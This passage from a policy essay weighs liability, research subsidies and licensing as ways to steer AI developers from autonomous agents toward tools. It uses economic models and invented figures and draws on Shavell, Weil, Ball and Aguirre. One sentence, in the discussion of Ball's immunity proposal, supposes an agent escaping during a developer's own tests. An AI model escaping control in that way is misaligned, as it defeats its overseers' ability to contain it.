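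In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which lets injured children claim compensation without proving fault and gives manufacturers broad protection from lawsuits. A tax on each dose pays for the compensation. The threat of liability hadn't brought a safer whooping cough vaccine to American infants in time to prevent the crisis. Japan had used a version with fewer side effects since 1981, but the United States didn't approve it for older children until 1991 or for infants until 1996, after manufacturers had gained their protection. This sequence doesn't prove that the protection produced the safer vaccine, because work on it had begun earlier.

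Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study provides better evidence. It examined three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 liability protection. According to Galasso and Luo, she found that the policies were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies raised demand for vaccines, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

Vaccine makers were vulnerable because they collected only a small part of the benefit. A vaccinated child also protects classmates, whose parents pay the maker nothing. Some AI tools have the same problem. Suppose a program that reads medical scans earns $50m a year and saves hundreds of lives, but its unavoidable errors do $60m of harm. Its maker would lose $10m a year under strict liability and stop selling it, while a careful maker would keep selling it under negligence.

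This is the best empirical argument for a lower tier in graded liability. The lower tier would make little difference to the hypothetical firm, but it determines whether the program that reads scans exists.

### Why research follows earlier research

Economists who study climate policy have a theory of how to move research from one technology to another, called directed technical change. The standard account is *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues. Their model has a clean technology, c, and a dirty one, d, and researchers work on whichever promises more profit. The ratio of the two profits, Π, is

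Π_c ÷ Π_d = (η_c ÷ η_d) × (p_c ÷ p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c ÷ L_d) × (A_c ÷ A_d).

- η is the chance that research succeeds.
- p is the price of what each technology produces, and α is the share of production costs that goes to machines.
- L is the number of workers using the technology, which measures the size of its market.
- A is how advanced the technology already is. Researchers build on earlier work, so a given discovery is worth more in the more advanced field.

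If the two technologies are good substitutes, the more advanced one tends to extend its lead. It is cheaper to use, so it attracts more users, which makes further research on it more profitable. Without intervention, researchers keep improving the dirty technology because it started ahead. But if a government shifts research to the clean technology for long enough, the clean technology takes the lead and the government can stop intervening.

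Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research. The tax makes people pay for the damage from burning fuel today, but it doesn't reward researchers for making later clean research easier. A government that used only a tax would have to set it higher than the damage justifies.

Liability corresponds to the tax, but compensation is limited to the harm the victim suffered. If agents stay ahead mainly because most past research went into them, damages equal to the harm may be too small to shift researchers toward tools, even if every court awards them promptly. A legislature could add punitive damages, but a subsidy for research on tools would address the problem more directly and avoid overcharging firms for agents whose benefits exceed their harm.

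### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Carmakers offer the best evidence that prices can redirect research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2016) uses patents for clean engines, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen, and for dirty engines that burn petrol or diesel. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of taxes, and companies do business in different countries. The study could therefore compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

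A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Patents for making conventional engines more efficient responded less strongly than clean patents, so carmakers didn't just improve what they already sold but shifted toward a different kind of product. The studies of medical devices mostly don't show such a shift.

Companies that already held many clean or dirty patents were also more likely to produce more of the same kind. In a simulation, fuel prices had to rise about 40% above their 2005 level for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within roughly fifteen years.

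These results give a rough idea of how a moderate price change might affect AI research. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic would have to charge about 22.5% more for its agents to cover $13.5bn a year in expected damages. If 80% of the industry's research goes to agents and 20% to tools, and research responds to this increase as car research responded to fuel prices, the share going to tools would rise to about 25%. The real response could be larger, because fuel is only part of the cost of driving, while the 22.5% applies to the whole price of an agent. It could be smaller if tools are a poor substitute for agents.

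Liability would probably create a weaker incentive than fuel prices do. Drivers pay for fuel every week, and carmakers know this when they design an engine. A developer might pay damages years later, or never, and may underestimate the risk. If the developer counted only half of its expected damages when setting prices, the share of research going to tools would rise to about 23%.

A large enough insurance premium or government fee charged only on agents would work more like a fuel price, because developers would pay it every year and could calculate how much they would save by selling tools instead.

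### Agents and tools that share a base model

A factory that makes petrol engines can't easily switch to batteries. AI companies can change direction more cheaply, because an agent and a tool often use the same base model, the general-purpose system produced by the longest and most expensive stage of training. The developer then adds training and software that either let the model act by itself or limit it to answering questions. A developer could move from agents to tools in months, perhaps with many of the same staff.

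Research could move back to agents just as easily. In the theory of directed technical change, a temporary policy works because the clean technology gradually overtakes the dirty one. Tools can't overtake agents in this way if research on tools improves agents equally.

Suppose research on the invented firm's tool raises the tool's profit by 10% a year. If the knowledge is useful only for tools, the agent's profit stays at $10bn. If all of it comes from improving a shared base model, the agent's potential profit also grows by 10% a year. The table shows how much more the firm could earn from the agent before liability.

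| Years of research on the tool | Agent's advantage, separate knowledge | Agent's advantage, shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.0bn | $4.0bn |
| 3 | $2.0bn | $5.3bn |
| 6 | None: the tool earns $0.6bn more | $7.1bn |

A government could end its support for tools after six years if tools and agents drew on separate knowledge. But if they shared a base model, the firm would have more reason each year to return to agents. After four years the agent's advantage would pass $5.8bn, the full liability gap under strict liability. A firm that could pay any judgment would then switch back to the agent, unless the agent's expected harm had also grown. So liability for agents would have to be permanent and keep up with their profits.

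Real research lies between these extremes. Better training data for a base model helps both agents and tools, but a developer learns little about building agents from a system trained only to forecast the weather or predict protein shapes.

Research subsidies would therefore steer the industry most reliably if they paid for specialised systems of this kind. A grant to make a general chatbot more capable would count as support for a tool, but the developer could use the result in its next agent. Specialised systems have smaller markets, so they would need more public money for each dollar of revenue. Agents will also be able to use these systems, but a company that has spent five years on weather forecasting could not start selling an agent within a few months.

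## Liability alone or liability with licensing

Liability and research subsidies both leave the choice of product to the company. Under a licensing law, a company would need official permission to develop or release an agent. The government could make permission depend on safety work, or refuse it altogether.

As of December 2026, no government appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and reduce the most serious risks. The Commission can order a model off the market, but developers don't need its approval beforehand. China comes closer to requiring a licence. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public, though models kept for a company's own research are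 exempt. Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of foundation models in the United States "anemic".

### Shavell's four questions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

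Liability lets a company decide how much care to take, which is an advantage when the company knows more than the regulator. Weil thinks this is the case for frontier AI, since government agencies understand the technology less well than the laboratories do. A developer knows more about how its own agent works, but it may not know more about the chance of catastrophe. In an earlier example, five firms estimated a 1% risk at between 0.3% and 1.7%, and the two most optimistic built the agent. A regulator that averaged all five estimates could get closer to the true risk than either of those two firms.

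Officials also lack information partly because developers decide what outsiders may see. Ramakrishnan notes that independent testers can test models only if the companies voluntarily give them access. Many testers used to work for those companies, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still have a financial stake in them. A licensing law could require companies to give access, which would reduce the government's disadvantage but not remove it.

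Firms' limited ability to pay favours regulation. A firm with $50bn can't lose more than that in a $500bn catastrophe, so under liability alone it ignores most of the expected harm. A licence condition still affects its decisions, because it must meet the condition before it earns anything.

Liability deters AI firms less when they have a chance of escaping a lawsuit. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to one developer, or the harm may be spread so thinly that nobody bothers to sue. Weil accepts that courts can't deal with some harms from AI at all. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and a system that OpenAI released too early hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible, so he thinks direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

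Administrative cost depends on how many companies the government has to examine, because a regulator must inspect even careful companies, while courts cost money mainly when something goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that roughly half of tort compensation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American vaccine programme. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and spending $100m to examine the invented firm's agent would be cheap if it prevented even a tenth of the $5bn in expected harm from a catastrophe. Liability is better suited to the businesses that use agents, since spending $1m to examine each of 100,000 of them would cost $100bn.

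Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment, and leave typical accidents mainly to liability. Frontier agents can cause both kinds of harm.

### Using both

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1984), companies differ in how much harm they would do in an accident. Each company knows how much harm it would do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across the industry, so it has to set one safety standard for everyone.

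Under liability alone, a company's expected liability is the same as in Shavell's model of judgment-proof firms, multiplied by the chance that victims sue. The company therefore spends too little on care if victims might not sue or if it couldn't pay in full. Under regulation alone, the best standard is the level of care that suits a company of average harmfulness, which is too high for the safest companies and too low for the most dangerous.

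A company that faces both liability and a licensing standard spends the larger of what the standard requires and what liability alone would lead it to spend. Invented figures show why the combination helps. Three developers can all pay for any accident they cause, but victims sue only 36% of the time. A developer that spends $10m on safety has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident, one that spends $20m has a 1 in 20 chance, and so on. The first three columns of figures show each developer's safety spending, and the last shows total safety spending plus expected harm, all in millions of dollars.

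| Rule | Accident would do $100m of harm | $400m | $1,600m | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 10 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| Liability alone | 6 | 12 | 24 | 159 |
| Regulation alone | 26 | 26 | 26 | 159 |
| Both | 16 | 16 | 24 | 154 |

With liability in place, the regulator can lower its standard from $26m to $16m. This spares the safest developer a lot of needless expense, and the most dangerous one still spends $24m because it fears lawsuits.

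If each developer owned only $100m, liability would lead all three to spend only $6m. The regulator would have to return to the $26m standard, and liability would add nothing. Most AI developers are in this position when the harm is a catastrophe, but for ordinary accidents they are closer to the case in the table. That suggests using licence conditions against catastrophes and liability for smaller harms.

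Shavell also considers a danger that affects every company and that only the regulator understands. Limited assets already weaken the incentive that liability gives companies to be careful, and if companies underestimate the danger, that incentive is weaker still. The regulator can correct this by raising the standard. An AI regulator would first have to learn about the danger, perhaps by comparing test results from competing developers.

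Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion about negligence in 1990. When companies can't tell how much care a court will demand, negligence liability alone may lead them to take too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum standard, which should be below the ideal level of care because liability provides a further incentive. AI developers face this uncertainty because courts have barely begun to say what reasonable care means for an agent.

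### What a licence does to the firm's choice

These models are about how carefully companies act, not which product they make. A licence for the invented firm might require $1bn of safety work on the agent, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. The table compares outcomes in billions of dollars, with both products under strict liability.

| Firm | Agent nets | Tool nets | Firm builds | Value to society |
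|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has $50bn, no licence | 8.5 | 5.8 | Agent with 1% risk | 4.0 |
| Has $50bn, licence required | 7.9 | 5.8 | Agent with 0.2% risk | 7.0 |
| Can pay in full, no licence | 7.0 | 5.8 | Agent with 0.2% risk | 7.0 |
| Can pay in full, but the safety work is impossible | 4.0 | 5.8 | Tool | 5.8 |

The licensed agent earns $10bn. Subtracting $1bn for the safety work, $1bn of ordinary harm and $1bn of remaining catastrophe risk leaves society with $7bn, which is $1.2bn more than it gets from the tool. As in the earlier examples, a firm that could pay any judgment would do the safety work voluntarily, but the firm with $50bn would do it only if a licence required it.

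A licence can therefore provide safety where liability fails because a firm is too poor to pay damages, yet still not move the firm from agents to tools. That should satisfy people who object to agents because they might cause a catastrophe, but those with other objections, such as the loss of jobs or of human control, would need a law aimed at those problems.

Licensing leads the firm to build the tool instead of the agent if the required safety work costs enough. Society would be better off with the tool if that work cost more than $2.2bn, but the firm with $50bn would still build the agent unless it cost more than $3.1bn, because the firm still ignores most of the remaining catastrophe risk.

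Doubt about whether the government will grant a licence has a stronger effect. Suppose the firm would net $9bn from a licensed agent under negligence, or $6bn if it started with the tool. If it developed the agent first and the government refused a licence, it could fall back on the tool, but it would reach the market late and earn only $3bn. The firm would therefore start with the tool if it put the chance of approval below 50%. Unlike expected damages, this doubt affects the research plan before the firm has built anything, and it affects a poor firm as much as a rich one.

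*Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm* (2011), by Giovanni Immordino, Marco Pagano and Michele Polo, compares freedom to innovate, penalties for harmful use, and a requirement of official authorisation. A strict rule can stop harmful uses of a discovery, but it can also deter companies from doing useful research. In their analysis, the best policy becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely, moving from freedom to penalties, then to lenient authorisation and finally to strict authorisation. By this reasoning, a graded law should require licensing at its top level and apply lighter rules below it. A legislature that believed catastrophe was very unlikely would have little reason to go beyond penalties.

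Irreversible harm strengthens the case for making companies wait. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that might turn out to be dangerous after businesses have come to rely on it and can't all switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best course is to adopt the technology gradually. If the potential damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt the technology more slowly when it improves faster.

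For example, suppose the agent's risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, and a year of limited trials would reveal which. Releasing the agent now is worth $4bn to society on average. If the firm waits for the results, it can release the agent, worth $8bn, if the risk is 0.2%, or build the $5.8bn tool if the risk is 1.8%. That averages $6.9bn, or about $6.2bn if the delay costs a tenth of the value. The firm with $50bn has no reason to wait, because it would release the agent even if the trials revealed the higher risk. A licence could restrict the agent to trials for the year, or to uses where mistakes are easy to undo.

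Licences can also restrain a company that is already in trouble. Ramakrishnan worries about a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the judgment. Like the losing firm in a race, it has little left to lose, so taking bigger risks could be its best hope of survival. Heavier liability would make this worse, but a regulator could suspend the developer's licence until the trial ended.

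### The disagreement over which should lead

Weil wants liability to be the main policy, with others filling the gaps. He argues that regulators are good at spreading known safety practices but can't easily make the best company improve on them. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability, so in his view no regulator could write rules that guarantee safety, short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for better methods itself.

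Aguirre would draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. His licensing requirements would range from notification for the least capable systems to numerical guarantees of safety and control before development for the most capable. If no developer can provide those guarantees, the law in effect bans the most capable systems until one can. He wants liability first because a legislature can clarify it quickly, but calls it the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk from a new technology. He compares AI to aircraft and medicines, which already have powerful regulators.

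The choice between liability alone and liability with licensing depends mainly on what should happen while the risk is disputed. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil points out that an approval system requires officials to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, which is hard when experts disagree. Liability doesn't require agreement, because each company acts on its own estimate and pays if it was wrong.

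The invented firm's case shows how confident a regulator may need to be before licensing an agent. If the $1bn of safety work succeeds, the agent is worth $7bn to society. If it fails and the risk stays at 1%, the agent is worth only $3bn. The tool is worth $5.8bn either way, so the regulator should approve the agent only if it is at least 70% confident that the work has succeeded. If experts were evenly split on whether it had, the regulator should refuse, even though half of them would say that refusing loses society $1.2bn.

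Under liability, the same split would let the most confident company go ahead. That is an advantage if its confidence comes from knowledge, but a danger if it is just the most optimistic of several companies. Weil's argument gives no way to tell these cases apart.

Weil accepts more regulation than his slogan suggests. He thinks some rules, along with government help on security, may be needed to stop foreign states from stealing models. He also calls his insurance requirement a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. In effect, the insurer would issue the licence, though it would mainly be concerned with claims it might have to pay.

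Ramakrishnan agrees with Weil that tort law is important for ordinary harm, but he prefers negligence to strict liability and thinks advance regulation is urgent. In September 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged, but in 2026 he writes that they are now emerging. He suggests that a legislature might require developers to investigate their risks, and might also penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe after failing to adopt a precaution that a comparable developer already used. The penalty would put some pressure on companies to match the most careful developer, but it would put no pressure on that developer to take further precautions.

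According to Ramakrishnan, Schwarcz and Wolff reach a broadly similar view from the history of cybersecurity. If insurers struggled to reward good security against hackers, who attack companies every day, they will probably find it harder to reward precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers, mentions that some have lobbied for stricter regulation of the activities they insure. So a government might not have to choose between liability and regulation.

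### How licensing can fail

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the industry tend to defer to it. The largest developers could help write licensing conditions that they already meet but newcomers can't afford to meet. He adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, though AI developers had begun to ask for binding rules by 2026.

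Other industries might capture the regulator too. Ball expects doctors, lawyers and teachers to lobby for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review whatever the AI produces. Such a rule would turn many agents into tools. It might prevent some mistakes, or it might only keep fees high, and supporters of steering would find it hard to tell which.

Rules can also fall behind the technology. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, while Ball says that companies update their models almost weekly. Ball points out that some legal thresholds missed the first reasoning models, even though these were plainly at the frontier. Developers had improved them mainly after the stage of training that the thresholds measured. A threshold that fits today's leading models may also cover small companies'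 models within a few years. Ball would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole, including their research and internal use of AI, which would cover agents that a developer never sells.

A legislature may create a regulator and then underfund it. Ball's example is the American agency that enforces export controls on advanced chips, which has had trouble getting enough money despite support from both parties.

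Licensing can also be too strict. Weil considers nuclear power much safer than coal, and he blames the American rules on it, tightened from 1974, for almost entirely stifling the industry. Officials who license agents have a similar incentive to be too strict, because they may lose their jobs if they approve an agent that causes a disaster, but nobody will blame them for a medical discovery that a rejected agent could have made.

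Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If a start-up would earn $1.2bn from an agent and $0.7bn from a tool, a licence condition on agents that costs $1bn to meet leaves only $0.2bn from the agent, so the start-up builds the tool. This is bad for competition between agents, but the licence condition does influence the companies that liability reaches least.

Ball proposes instead that private bodies compete to regulate developers. A government commission would authorise these bodies, which would set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If a body overlooked violations, the commission could revoke its authorisation, and every developer it had certified would lose the legal protection that came with certification. Ball intends this to stop companies from choosing the most lenient body. The penalty may be too indiscriminate to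 use, because careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

### Whether a licence should protect its holder from lawsuits

Ball proposes giving certified developers immunity from tort claims over what users do with their models. The immunity wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or an agent that escaped during the developer's own tests. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay when a customer uses it to commit fraud. He also imagines a world in which people had no higher reasoning until someone found a spring whose water gave it to them and began selling the water. In that world, holding the seller liable for everything people did with their intelligence would end the business.

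The comparison with telephone companies is fair for uses that an AI developer can't detect or prevent. But a developer that runs its own models can watch for fraud and stop it, while telephone companies don't usually listen to calls. Ball's proposal would also make agents more attractive to build if criminals can do more damage with them than with tools.

American law is inconsistent about whether official approval should block lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally couldn't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that had passed a federal agency's strictest review. A year later it let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that the same agency had approved.

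Broad immunity from lawsuits can undo the benefit of combining licences with liability. In the example of the three developers, the regulator could set a low standard of $16m because fear of lawsuits made the most dangerous developer spend $24m. If meeting the standard protected developers from all claims, that developer would cut its spending to $16m. The total cost to society would rise from $154m to about $180m, more than under liability alone. A regulator that grants immunity therefore has to set a higher standard and rely more on its own knowledge.

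Immunity for licensed agents can also change which product a firm builds. Suppose the licence condition for the invented agent cost $3bn instead of $1bn. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would net $5bn from the licensed agent, so it would build the $5.8bn tool. With immunity, it would net $7bn from the agent and build that instead, although the agent would still be worth only $5bn to society. Aguirre wants compliance with regulation to become the safe harbour from strict liability once the regulation exists. For the systems he worries about most, licence conditions would then be almost the only thing steering firms toward tools.

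As a compromise, Ball suggests a weaker version of his scheme in which a licence would create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. He also suggests limiting full immunity to incidents below a threshold, such as $500m of property damage. Developers would then remain liable for catastrophes, where their inability to pay matters most, but not for smaller accidents that they can afford.

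A more useful limit would protect a developer only against claims over dangers that it had disclosed and the regulator had examined. Disclosing a test result that might otherwise help a plaintiff would then protect the developer, giving it a reason to look for problems and report them. It would remain liable for dangers it had hidden or never looked for. The regulator would need enough expertise to understand the disclosures, or developers could gain immunity by overwhelming it with reports.
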